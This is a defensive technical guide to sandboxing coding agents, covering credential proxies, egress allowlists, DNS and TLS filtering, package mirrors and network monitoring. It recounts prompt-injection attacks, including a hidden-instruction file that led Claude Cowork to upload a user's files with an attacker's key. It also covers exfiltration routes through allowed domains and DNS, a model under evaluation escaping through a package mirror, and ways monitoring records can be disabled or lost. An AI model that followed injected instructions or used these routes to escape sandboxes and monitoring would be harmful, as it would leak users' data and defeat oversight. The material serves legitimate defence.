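Anthropic moved to the same placement in Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on its own servers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the harness, the session's log and the agent's code originally shared one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. The container also held credentials, and a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker who obtained the tokens could have used them to start new sessions without restrictions.

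After the redesign, the harness calls the container like any other tool, by sending a name and some input and receiving text. If the container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model and can start another container. The median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer waited for containers they might never use. Moving the harness out of the sandbox was a clearer gain here than in Cowork, because it moved to a server that Anthropic runs rather than to a user's laptop full of private files.

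### The whole agent inside

Running the entire agent in a container or virtual machine puts its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers behind the same boundary as its commands. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a research preview in November 2026, does this without a container by applying bubblewrap or Seatbelt to the whole Claude Code process. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes running the whole agent in a microVM. Anthropic tells users to always use one of these arrangements when they turn off permission prompts, and considers the shell-only sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work.

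If no harness runs outside the container, the agent can't request exceptions to its restrictions. A developer who wants to give it access to another folder or to a database on the host has to change the container's configuration. This is inconvenient, but the developer decides what to allow before work starts, without the pressure of a half-finished task.

The main drawback of running the harness inside the sandbox is that the sandbox must let it reach the model provider and write to its own settings directory. The harness usually needs a credential to reach the provider, and code that the agent runs may be able to read that credential. Unless the developer protects the files in the settings directory, a session can leave behind a hook or MCP server that runs without a sandbox the next time Claude Code starts normally.

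For a developer working alone, the shell-only sandbox is adequate for supervised work on familiar code, provided the MCP servers and hooks are trustworthy. For unattended work, the whole agent should run inside the sandbox, with as few credentials as possible. A company that hosts agents for others can do better by running the harness on a separate server, so that neither it nor its credentials share a machine with the code.

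### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

Coding agents read settings from the project they open, and some of those settings name programs to run. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust the project's folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's code run before the user answered.

In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change. The repository's settings file contained a hook. Claude Code read the file while starting up, and the hook ran before the trust prompt appeared. The shell sandbox would not have helped, because hooks run outside it.

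Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads or runs the project's settings. GCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) lists one of the flaws as fixed in version 1.0.111. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported that attackers could also use malicious project settings to steal a user's Anthropic API key, the credential used to authorise and bill calls to the model.

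Google had a related problem with Gemini CLI, which OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) rates 10.0, the highest severity score. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reports that when the program ran without a user present, as in automated builds, it automatically trusted the workspace and loaded the workspace's settings and environment variables. Moving a prompt earlier doesn't solve this because nobody is there to answer it, so the operator has to decide in advance which projects to trust.

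The fixes also leave much to the user's judgement. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports the security company Adversa AI's finding that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI start helper programs named in a folder's files once the user trusts that folder. In most cases, the trust prompt has "yes" already selected.

Codex added a separate review for hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has skipped any new or changed hook until the user approves its exact definition, unless an administrator manages the hook. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found that this review does not cover the contents of the scripts a hook calls, and that a trusted project could still start a local MCP server without a second review. Datadog sells software that detects such attacks, but its main advice costs nothing to follow.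 The company suggests treating a decision to trust a project as a decision to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials.

Attackers already use this route. Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects.

### Why an environment variable exposes a key

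Suppose the developer in the running example also wants the agent to upload the finished fix to GitHub, which requires an access token. Developers commonly put the token in an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up. When one process starts another, the new process normally receives a copy of all its environment variables. The harness passes them to the shell, which passes them to `pytest` and to the new package's installation script. As a result, every command can read the token, even though only the upload needs it.

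Blocking access to files doesn't protect a token that processes already have in memory. In June 2026, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherited the harness's environment by default, including any credentials, as Anthropic warned. Users can list variables for Claude Code to remove before each sandboxed command, but as of October there was no built-in list, so any variable they forgot would stay readable. An encrypted vault doesn't protect a secret that a program later copies into the environment, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out.

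One remedy is to limit what the token can do. Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a token that can do only what both the user and Mistral's app have permission to do. OpenAI assumes that code in an agent's environment can read the key that connects the environment to OpenAI's service, so it gives that key no other use. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited, single-session token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

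Tokens can also expire quickly. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes giving each agent a token that proves its identity, which the agent exchanges for a very short-lived access token. Many services do not support this exchange, so operators who use them have to build it.

Anthropic's more basic objection to relying on limited tokens is that whoever sets the limits has to guess what a model could do with the remaining access, and models keep getting better at finding uses for it. This is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox where possible, but those tokens still need limits, which reduce what the agent can do with a token even if it never sees it.

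### Adding the real credential outside the sandbox

The cloud version of Claude Code uses a proxy, an intermediary program outside the sandbox, to keep the GitHub token away from the agent. Anthropic described the process in October 2025:

1. The git program in the sandbox sends its request to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request. For an upload, it checks that the changes are going to the branch set for the session.
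3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and sends the request on to GitHub.

Anthropic says the real token stays encrypted on its servers and never enters the session's virtual machine. Malicious code could copy the limited credential, but the proxy would still apply the same checks to anything sent with it.

For git, Managed Agents uses the repository's token to download the code and then puts the token in git's connection settings, so the agent never has to handle it. Git commonly stores these settings in a plain text file, and Anthropic does not explain what stops other code in the sandbox from reading the token there. Managed Agents has a stronger arrangement for other tools, in which a proxy fetches the credential from a vault outside the sandbox and makes the call itself.

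Cloudflare's outbound handlers apply the idea to any web service. A handler is a short program that the operator assigns to a destination, such as a company's private code server. The agent's code sends an ordinary request with no secret in it. After the request leaves the sandbox, Cloudflare passes it to the handler, which adds the secret and forwards the request. The handler can identify which sandbox sent the request, so it can use a different secret for each one, and it can also log or refuse requests. The agent's code needs no special changes to work with a handler.

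A proxy cannot add a token to an ordinary HTTPS request because the request is encrypted. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* offers two solutions. The proxy can decrypt the traffic, which requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate, or the agent can call a tool that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox. Decryption works for many services at once but involves managing certificates. Using tools avoids that work, but each service needs its own tool.

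Claude Code can also do this on a developer's own machine. Its masking feature gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the token, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token in requests to approved hosts. Masking needs an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Without it, the placeholder reaches the server and the login fails, but the token isn't exposed.

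According to Anthropic, the proxy supplies the token to every allowed host that a command sends the placeholder to, unless the developer specifies which hosts should receive it. The developer can also mask only part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can read the real file by default, so a typo in the pattern can expose the secret.

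Programs use Amazon's cloud keys to sign each request and do not send the secret itself, so the proxy has to calculate a new signature with the real key. It cannot do this for some kinds of request, including streaming uploads, and those fail.

Codex cloud instead removes secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a set-up phase, in which scripts have internet access and can use secrets to install what the project needs, followed by an agent phase, which has no internet access by default. Ordinary environment variables last through both phases, so a key saved as one instead of as a secret remains available to the agent.

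This approach is simple and needs no credential proxy, but it works only for secrets the agent doesn't need later. It could supply a password for downloading a private package, but not a token for uploading the fix at the end. Set-up is also exposed, because a malicious package that runs code as it installs can reach both the secrets and the internet. And if a set-up script writes a secret to a file, deleting the original variable doesn't delete the copy. Codex may keep the container's state for up to 12 hours, and for business customers, everyone with access to the environment shares that state.

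### What the agent can still do

An agent can still use a credential that it cannot read. In the running example, the git proxy would prevent the agent from stealing the GitHub token or changing another branch. The agent could still upload faulty code to the permitted branch, or include a private file from the workspace. The proxy would treat both as normal uploads.

Operators can reduce this risk by limiting what each request may do. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the user pastes a GitHub token into the conversation and asks Claude to upload a script. The upload fails because the sandbox's default policy lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it. This policy applies even though the agent has the token, but only to traffic that passes through the proxy. The token may also remain in the conversation after the task ends.

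A proxy also has to handle credentials brought in from outside the system. In one attack on Claude Cowork, a malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was an approved destination. Keeping the user's credentials in the host's password store made no difference, since the attack did not need them. Anthropic changed the system so that requests from the virtual machine to its service must carry the token issued to that machine.

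Giving the agent no credential is often the safest choice. The package in the running example comes from a public registry, so neither the installation nor the tests need one. The agent can leave its fix in the workspace for the developer to read and upload, so it doesn't need access to GitHub either.

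## How can an agent's outbound network connections be restricted?

The developer in the running example can keep every credential away from the agent, but the agent still has to download a package, and the connection it uses can also carry source code out of the sandbox. Egress is traffic that leaves a sandbox. The safest way to control it is to start with no network access and allow only the connections the task needs.

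### Starting with no network

On Linux, a harness can start a command in a network namespace with no outside connection. Docker's `--network none` option does the same for a container. According to Anthropic, direct connections to other machines and name lookups then fail inside the container.

In June 2026, Codex gave commands no network access by default, either on the user's machine or in OpenAI's cloud. According to OpenAI's documentation, one local setting granted network access and a separate one started the proxy that applied the user's domain rules. A user who changed only the first gave commands unrestricted internet access.

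A policy that allows no domains is also worth testing. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in which such a policy could leave the network open. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16 of the runtime. To check for this kind of bug, a developer can have the agent run a command that contacts an outside server and confirm that the command fails.

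### One channel to a proxy

The operator can then give the sandbox a single way out through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each outbound request. For a container with no network, the operator can mount a Unix domain socket connected to a proxy on the host. A microVM can use vsock, a similar link between guest and host.

By convention, programs in the sandbox read the proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Common tools like curl, pip, npm and git follow this convention, but nothing forces a program to do so. The `fetch()` function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores the variables by default. Even harmless code can therefore bypass a proxy that depends on these variables.

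OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex had this weakness. It pointed the variables at a dead address and made the usual SSH commands fail, which stopped many ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls this only "advisory". The team could not add a firewall rule for sandboxed commands alone, because Windows Firewall can match a user or a program but not the special identity that marked those commands. A rule for the developer's account would have blocked the developer too, and a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the machine. The final design therefore runs offline commands under a separate account.

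Programs must use the proxy if the operating system gives them no other route to the network. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, commands run in a namespace with no connection to the user's network, and a relay carries their traffic to the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The environment variables then only help programs find the proxy, and a program that ignores them gets an error. Docker sends every outbound TCP connection from its agent sandboxes, including web and SSH traffic, through a proxy on the host and blocks other protocols by default.

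Some legitimate programs stop working under this arrangement. According to Anthropic, plain `ssh` and most database drivers cannot connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed host. Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox, but this removes the file limits as well as the network limits. If the operator controls the network, a better option is to redirect all outbound connections to a transparent proxy, which programs can use without any settings.

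The proxy restricts only programs whose traffic goes through it. OpenAI's *Permissions* states that Codex's domain rules apply to local commands, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have their own controls.

### An allowlist for the running example

An allowlist names the permitted destinations, and the proxy refuses everything else. In the running example, pip looks up the package at `pypi.org`, Python's public registry, and downloads it from `files.pythonhosted.org`. Suppose the agent's commands also need to fetch the package's documentation from `example.org`, which has a separate server for uploads. In the settings that OpenAI documented in June 2026, a suitable policy would be:

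```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true

[features.network_proxy.domains]
"pypi.org" = "allow"
"*.pythonhosted.org" = "allow"
"**.example.org" = "allow"
"uploads.example.org" = "deny"
```

A plain hostname matches only itself. The pattern `*.` matches subdomains but not the domain itself, and `**.` matches both. A denial always overrides a permission. These rules decide five requests as follows:

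| Requested host | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pypi.org` | Allowed | Exact match |
| `upload.pypi.org` | Refused | An exact entry does not cover subdomains |
| `files.pythonhosted.org` | Allowed | `*.` covers subdomains |
| `example.org` | Allowed | `**.` covers the domain itself |
| `uploads.example.org` | Refused | The denial overrides `**.example.org` |

Blocking `upload.pypi.org` matters because people publish packages there. The entry `**.pypi.org` would let the agent reach that server, and code carrying an attacker's PyPI token could then publish the company's source code there. The allowlist would also block a request to send the cloud key to an unlisted server.

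The same list can allow different connections in another product. Docker's *Policies* treats exact names and `*.` patterns as Codex does. The firewall in GitHub's *Network Permissions* automatically includes all subdomains, so the entry `pypi.org` would allow the upload server too. Docker and Claude Code can limit an entry to one port, but Codex strips simple port numbers from its patterns. Anyone who copies a list between products should test some hosts that are meant to be blocked as well as those meant to be allowed.

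Some organisations configure the product to ask for approval before connecting to unlisted hosts instead of blocking them. The policy that OpenAI (2026) published for its own use of Codex allows a few expected domains, denies the text-sharing site `pastebin.com` and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The explicit denial stops anyone from approving `pastebin.com` in a hurry. It would be redundant under a strict allowlist, which blocks every unlisted host.

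In manual mode, Claude Code also asks the user whether to allow unlisted hosts. If the user allows a host and chooses not to be asked again, it saves a rule that allows the host in later sessions. The rule covers both sandboxed commands and the web-fetching tool, so allowing a host for one also allows it for the other. A list built from these answers can allow more access than the user realises.

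The `strictAllowlist` setting makes Claude Code block connections to hosts outside the allowlist without prompting the user. It is most important for unattended work. When the user bypasses permission prompts, Claude Code lets commands reach unlisted hosts unless this setting, or an administrator's equivalent, is on.

In auto mode, recent versions of Claude Code can allow access to hosts for one command at a time. The model lists the hosts the command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. In the running example, `pip install` would get access to the two package hosts, and the test run would get none. This helps against harmful code that runs only during the tests, but code that runs during installation can still connect to the package hosts.

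### What a filter can check during a download

Running `pip install` involves a name lookup, a connection, a TLS handshake and a request. Each step gives a filter different information.

The installer has the registry's name and uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up its numerical address. If a firewall blocks web traffic and every other connection but leaves DNS open, data can still leave the sandbox in the names being looked up. When a resolver receives a query for a name it has no stored answer for, it passes the query to the server responsible for that domain, and whoever runs that server can read the data.

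An explicit proxy removes the need for DNS inside the sandbox. The installer gives the proxy a hostname, and the proxy looks it up. Claude Code's proxy looks up a name only after it has passed the allowlist, so a refused name produces no DNS query. If software in the sandbox still does its own lookups, the operator can provide a resolver that answers only for permitted names.

The proxy then connects to an address and a port. A filter on addresses works for any program, whether or not its traffic is encrypted, and can block whole ranges at once. It can't reliably distinguish websites, because many sites may share an address and one site's addresses change over time. For this reason, OpenAI calls the firewall in its example development container a starting point. It advises users who rely on domain rules to refresh the addresses as DNS answers expire, or to use a DNS-aware firewall.

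The installer next asks the proxy for a tunnel to `pypi.org` and uses it to perform a TLS handshake with the registry, which sets up the encryption for HTTPS. A hostname filter can refuse the tunnel before any of the request leaves, but it relies on the name the program supplied. Anthropic warns that code may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different site, a technique called domain fronting, and that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can also let data out.

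The installer sends its request only after the handshake. The request includes a method, a path and sometimes a body. Downloads usually use the GET method, and POST sends data. The tunnel hides all of this from a hostname filter, so an upload to an allowed host looks like a download. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can allow GET requests for package files and refuse everything else.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex cloud users can restrict the agent's HTTP requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only read data. This would block OpenAI's example of an attack, in which a bug report asks the agent to run a script that uses a POST request to send the latest code change to an outside server. Data could still leak, because a GET request can carry it in the URL.

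The proxy for local Codex has a similar "limited" mode, but its documentation contradicts itself about HTTPS. One passage in the May 2026 copy packaged with Zerobox, another sandboxing tool, says the proxy blocks HTTPS in this mode unless it can decrypt the traffic. Another says the encrypted tunnel stays open and the method limit does not apply. Users who rely on this mode can send a harmless POST over HTTPS to check whether the proxy refuses it.

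### Private addresses and changing DNS answers

The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so it can often reach internal systems that the sandbox can't. It has to refuse requests for these systems unless the task needs them. For example, the loopback address 127.0.0.1 leads back to the proxy's own machine, and addresses that begin with 10 lead to servers on a private network. On many cloud machines, 169.254.169.254 leads to a metadata service, which describes the machine and may issue temporary credentials for the cloud account.

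Checking hostnames alone doesn't protect these addresses, because a domain's owner decides which address its name leads to. Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name led to. As of October 2026, it refused a name that led only to loopback addresses, to the range that includes the metadata service, or to the user's own machine. An allowed name could still lead to a company server on a private network. Codex also blocked connections to private networks unless the user made an exception.

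Claude Code's rule is more convenient in an office where agents need to reach internal servers, but Codex's rule is safer where they don't. When Claude Code sends traffic through a company's own proxy, it skips its check because the proxy does the lookup. The proxy then has to do the checking instead.

Developers often need some local access, for example to test a website running on their own machine. OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex allows local connections. On a Mac, though, Claude Code's option for local access lets commands connect to every service on the machine, including those that require no password. Allowing only one local address is safer where the product supports it.

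A DNS answer can also change after the check. In DNS rebinding, a domain's owner first supplies a public address, which passes the check, and then an internal one for the actual connection. Codex refuses names whose lookup fails or times out, but OpenAI says this check reduces the risk without eliminating it. In a complete defence, the proxy would connect to the address it had checked, without a second lookup. Where hostile DNS is a realistic threat, OpenAI recommends another control at a lower layer.

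### A firewall beneath the proxy

A firewall that sandboxed code cannot change can back up the harness's own network limits. For cloud deployments, Anthropic recommends placing agent containers on a private network with no route to the internet and blocking all outbound traffic except to a proxy. If the harness fails to apply its limits, as Anthropic's runtime once did, the commands still have no direct route to the internet.

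These rules do not help when the proxy allows a bad request, since the firewall must allow the proxy's traffic. The proxy's machine therefore needs its own outbound rules, which should block private and metadata addresses regardless of which domain name resolved to them. This firewall can be much simpler than the proxy because it doesn't need a list of the websites the agent may use. It also doesn't need to be updated when DNS answers change, because the blocked ranges stay the same.

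On a personal laptop, the sandbox's own limits may be the only restriction on an agent's outbound connections. The Windows version of Codex is an exception because it has its own firewall rule.

### What TLS inspection costs

TLS lets a program check that it is talking to the real site. A proxy that decrypts traffic has to replace the site's certificate with its own, and programs accept the replacement only if the sandbox trusts the authority that signed it. The operator has to create that authority, install its certificate in each sandbox and protect its private key. Anyone who stole the key could impersonate any site to the machines that trust the authority, so only the sandbox should trust it, not the developer's whole computer.

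Some programs fail even with the certificate installed, because they keep their own list of trusted authorities or accept only one certificate. On macOS, tools such as `gh` and `terraform` may reject certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox. For users with a decrypting proxy, Anthropic provides a setting that fixes this but weakens the sandbox's network isolation.

The proxy also handles passwords, tokens and private code in readable form, so an attacker who controls it can read everything the agent sends. Decrypting traffic does not by itself filter it. For example, as of October 2026, Claude Code's experimental decryption setting did not check the contents of requests.

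Users who want such checks have to supply their own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address check do not apply to traffic that goes through this proxy, so it has to do all three jobs. Claude Code uses two proxy ports, and a sandboxed command can connect to either. If the user replaces the proxy on only one port, commands can use whichever is more permissive. The failure of Anthropic's own proxy suggests that established programs such as Envoy, Squid and mitmproxy are a better basis for a replacement than new code.

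TLS inspection is worth the effort when the agent needs a service where outsiders can also receive data, such as a code-hosting site. If the agent only needs to download packages, a short allowlist or a package mirror is usually more effective and takes less work.

### Everything an allowed domain can do

An allowlist entry for a host permits every function that the host offers. Codex cloud's preset list, "Common dependencies", contained 71 domains in both June 2025 and May 2026, whereas the package download in the running example needs only two hosts. The list includes `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`, where anyone can open an account and store data. In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Codex agent internet access* that any domain on the list might offer an unexpected way to send data out.

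A preset list is still tempting because OpenAI says finding the right domains may take some trial and error. Clear reports of blocked requests make a short list easier to maintain. When the firewall for Copilot's cloud agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request so the developer knows the agent tried to reach an address outside the list.

The attack on Claude Cowork described in the previous section used the domain `api.anthropic.com`. Cowork limited outbound traffic to a list of domains, which had to include this one because the product cannot work without Anthropic's own service. The security company PromptArmor published the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview.

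The attack uploaded the user's files to Anthropic's file storage service, the Files API, using the attacker's own key. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the hostname. PromptArmor says the attack exploited a known but unfixed flaw in Claude's code execution environment.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, because allowing its own domain had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

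Anthropic could not remove the domain, so it restricted which requests could use it. A new proxy inside the virtual machine checks each request for the machine's own session token. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent, because those fetches would have given data another way out.

Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code that takes full control of the virtual machine may be able to tamper with the check. A proxy on the host that serves only that virtual machine could apply the same rule and would be harder for that code to reach.

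Other operators can use the same approach for any service that the agent has to log in to, provided the proxy can read the requests. The proxy supplies the approved credential and refuses requests that contain a different one.

### Package mirrors

A package mirror, also called a package proxy, is a server that downloads packages from public registries and passes them on to an organisation's own machines. The sandbox then needs access to only this internal server instead of the public registries. The mirror receives each request directly, so it can check its method and path without impersonating another site.

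However, a package mirror has bugs like any other program, and it often has far more network access than the sandbox. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws this lesson from a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under evaluation reached the internet through flaws in the package mirror its sandbox allowed. If code in the sandbox takes over a permitted server, it gains that server's connections. People who write allowlists usually think about what data could leave through each entry and may never consider that the server itself could be taken over.

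GitLab recommends blocking every route that an installer does not use, including the mirror's administration pages, its configuration and the function that exchanges an old access token for a new one. The operator should also limit the mirror's outbound connections to the registries it serves, so that an attacker who took over the mirror could not reach the rest of the internet. GitLab also advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as though it faced the public internet. This means installing security updates quickly and not trusting a request just because it comes from the company's network.

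The sandbox should have read-only access to the package mirror. If an agent can publish to the mirror, a compromised run can plant a package that other developers later install. Where the mirror requires a login, each run should have its own token, which permits only downloads and expires when the run ends. The operator can then cancel one run's access without affecting the others and can tell which run made a request. The mirror must verify each token properly, or an agent could edit its read-only token to give itself permission to publish.

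A mirror that fetches any package on request will pass on a malicious one just as the public registry would. An organisation can restrict the mirror to reviewed packages, but the agent then has to wait for someone to review each new package it needs. That delay is tolerable in the running example, where the fix needs one package, but much harder to accept in a project that changes its dependencies every day.

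For a single developer, maintaining a package mirror is probably more work than it is worth, and an allowlist with two hosts is enough. A company that runs hundreds of sandboxes can spread the work across all of them and block a bad package in one place.

### Offline, cached or live access

Working offline gives the strongest protection. By default, Codex cloud runs set-up scripts that install packages before the agent starts work offline. This suits the running example if the developer already knows which package the fix needs. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs a package, it has to stop and ask, or look for a fix that avoids the package. It also can't read the package's current documentation, so it may guess how the package works.

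Cached search results restore some of the web access an agent loses when its connections are restricted. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The agent can look up documentation without contacting the website, so the site's owner can't receive data through the search or prepare a special page for the agent. The index may be out of date, which is a problem if the agent needs documentation for a package released last week. Cached pages can also contain injected instructions, and OpenAI tells users to treat them as untrusted. OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex required cached search. Search defaults to live results when Codex runs with full access, so users who run it that way should check this setting.

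Live internet access lets the agent install any package, read the newest documentation and test code against real services. It also exposes the agent to malicious instructions on any page it opens and allows stolen data to be sent to many destinations. This may be acceptable for work on public code in a disposable sandbox with no credentials, but not on a laptop that holds a company's source code and cloud key.

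Search and shell commands do not need the same level of network access. In the running example, the agent can look up the documentation through cached search, so the `example.org` entries are unnecessary. Its commands then need to reach only the two package hosts during installation, and the tests can run offline unless the project requires a connection.

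## How is an agent's network activity monitored?

The allowlist in the running example leaves two package hosts open, and code in the sandbox could misuse either one. Monitoring means recording what crosses the network and looking for traffic that the task should not produce. It also tests the restrictions, because a successful connection to a host outside the allowlist means that one of them has failed.

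### Four records of one download

Suppose pip downloads the new package from `files.pythonhosted.org` through an egress proxy. Four kinds of record could describe the download, with entries like these:

| Record | What the entry might contain |
|---|---|
| Connection summary | 14:03:07, from the proxy to 203.0.113.20, port 443, lasted 1.8 seconds, 2 KB sent, 3.4 MB received |
| DNS query | 14:03:07, the proxy's machine looked up `files.pythonhosted.org`, answer 203.0.113.20 |
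| Proxy decision | 14:03:07, `files.pythonhosted.org`, port 443, allowed by the domain list |
| Full request contents | A GET request for one package file, its headers, and the file itself |

A monitor at a point such as the host's network interface or a company's internet gateway produces connection summaries. Zeek, an open-source monitor, records each connection's time, addresses, ports, protocol and duration, and the number of bytes sent each way. Summaries cover encrypted traffic and traffic from programs that bypass the proxy. They leave out the content, and an address often doesn't identify a website.

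When traffic passes through a proxy, the monitor's position determines which end of the connection its summary identifies. A monitor on the internet side of the proxy records the proxy as the source instead of the sandbox, and one on the sandbox side records the proxy as the destination instead of the actual server.

DNS records come from the resolver, the server that answers lookups. They include names that a program looked up but never connected to, but miss connections made directly to an IP address and repeat visits where the program has cached the answer. If an explicit proxy does all the lookups, DNS records add little to the proxy's own records. They are still useful as a test, because a sandbox set up this way should send no DNS queries, and even one should trigger an alert.

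A proxy's decision log shows how the policy treated each request. According to the May 2026 documentation for Codex's proxy, in the copy packaged with Zerobox, each entry gives the time to the millisecond, the host, port and HTTP method, the result (allow, deny or ask) and the reason. The proxy deliberately leaves out the full URL, so an upload to an allowed host would look like any other permitted connection.

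A proxy that decrypts traffic can record the full contents of each request. Reviewers can then tell a package download from an upload of source code, but not for traffic the proxy cannot decrypt. The log will also contain tokens and private code, and a later section covers how much of that to keep. A proxy can instead record only the method, path and size of each request, which is usually enough to spot an upload.

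For a single developer, a log of the proxy's decisions is the most useful record for the effort. A company should also collect connection summaries from its gateway. Separate software produces these summaries, so they can show traffic that never passed through the proxy.

### Why collection belongs outside the sandbox

Code that takes control of a sandbox can stop a monitor running inside it, delete the monitor's records or write false ones. A monitor on the host or the gateway keeps working even if the agent's code gains root access in the sandbox.

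Records can also be lost without an attacker. Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex can all export events through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending event records to a server called a collector. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Cowork's exporter ran inside the virtual machine. If an organisation restricted network access and forgot to add its collector to the allowlist, the events were lost without an error. By November, Anthropic had moved the exporter to the user's device by default. For sessions that still ran in the virtual machine, Cowork added the collector to the allowlist automatically.

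Similarly, OpenAI warns that when the command-line version of Codex runs with network access off, its events cannot reach the collector. Codex also sends events in batches and sends any remaining events when it shuts down, so a crash could lose the last few. A proxy on the host can lose records too. The open-source *nono-proxy 0.61.2* keeps its audit events in a fixed-size list, and once the list is full, it drops new events and writes a warning.

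The project that the agent works on should not control the monitoring either. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a repository's configuration, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Claude Code does not let a repository choose where telemetry events are sent, but as of October 2026 a repository could still turn off a whole category of events. Anthropic says an administrator can prevent this by locking the setting centrally. Claude Code also does not pass its telemetry settings to the commands it runs, so they do not inherit the collector's address or password.

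A broken exporter and an idle agent both produce an empty log, so operators should test the whole path from agent to log. They can do this by submitting a prompt and checking that the matching event arrives. They can also raise an alert when the proxy records traffic from a machine that has sent no agent events.

### From a connection back to a tool call

A proxy record shows that something contacted a host. To find out which command did it and what the user had requested, an investigator has to match that record with the harness's events.

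Claude Code labels its events with identifiers for the session, the user's prompt and the tool call. Filtering by `prompt.id` returns every event that followed from one prompt. The proxy and the gateway don't have these identifiers, so their records usually have to be matched to Claude Code's events by time.

Suppose Claude Code logs the end of the `pip install` call at 14:03:12.8, with a duration of 9.4 seconds. The command therefore started at 14:03:03.4, and the download at 14:03:07 happened while it was running. If nothing else was running in that sandbox, the investigator can attribute the download to the installation.

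If the proxy's clock is ten seconds fast, the proxy stamps its record 14:03:17, after the installation ended, and the investigator may blame the test run that came next. All the machines involved, including any virtual machine that produces records, should therefore set their clocks from the same source. A virtual machine's clock can be wrong after a pause, so it is worth checking when the laptop running it has just woken from sleep.

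Even perfectly synchronized clocks can't show which command opened a connection if two commands run at once, or if a command leaves a process running in the background after the tool call has finished. Process identifiers can help identify the command in these cases, because the host can record which process opened a connection and the chain of parent processes leads back to the harness. The same process can have one identifier inside a container and another on the host, so a record needs to specify which one it uses.

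A proxy makes it harder to trace an outside connection to the command that caused it, because the proxy itself opens that connection. The investigator has to find the matching connection between the command and the proxy, using the command's local port number. Some monitors, including Zeek, can label a connection with a Community ID, a standard identifier that lets different tools recognize the same connection. The connections on either side of a proxy get different IDs, so the Community ID can't be used to match them.

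Products only partly support matching network records to the tool calls that caused them. Codex's proxy records can include a conversation identifier, but the documented fields do not include a tool call identifier, so an investigator can find the right session directly but has to infer the command from the time. Claude Code has a beta feature that passes an identifier for the current tool call to shell commands through the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable. Programs that support it can add the identifier to their own records. This is useful for debugging those programs, but a malicious package cannot be relied on to report its connections.

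A more dependable method is to give each session its own sandbox and its own route to the proxy, so the proxy can label every request with the session it came from. An organisation that needs to know for certain which command made each request can do the same for each command, though this increases start-up time.

Claude Code's event counter restarts when the user resumes a session, which can mislead an investigator about the order of events. Anthropic therefore recommends sorting by timestamp and using the counter only to break ties. The format of Claude Code's stored transcripts also changes between versions, which can break software that links them to telemetry.

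### How OpenAI reads the records together

In May 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its employees' use of Codex. Ordinary security logs show that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to connect, but not why. OpenAI therefore also collects Codex's OpenTelemetry events, which cover the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and the connections that the proxy allowed or refused. OpenAI chose to include the text of prompts, which Codex leaves out by default.

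An investigation starts with an alert from the security software on an employee's computer. An AI triage agent then reads the Codex events from the same session, including the original request, the tool calls and any network block. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was expected, an honest mistake or something to escalate.

In the running example, security software might flag an unfamiliar script that connects to the internet moments after it appears on the laptop. The Codex events could record that the developer asked for a fix, the agent ran `pip install`, and the proxy allowed a connection to a package host. The alert would then look routine, although the script would look much more suspicious if the proxy had also refused a connection to an unknown server.

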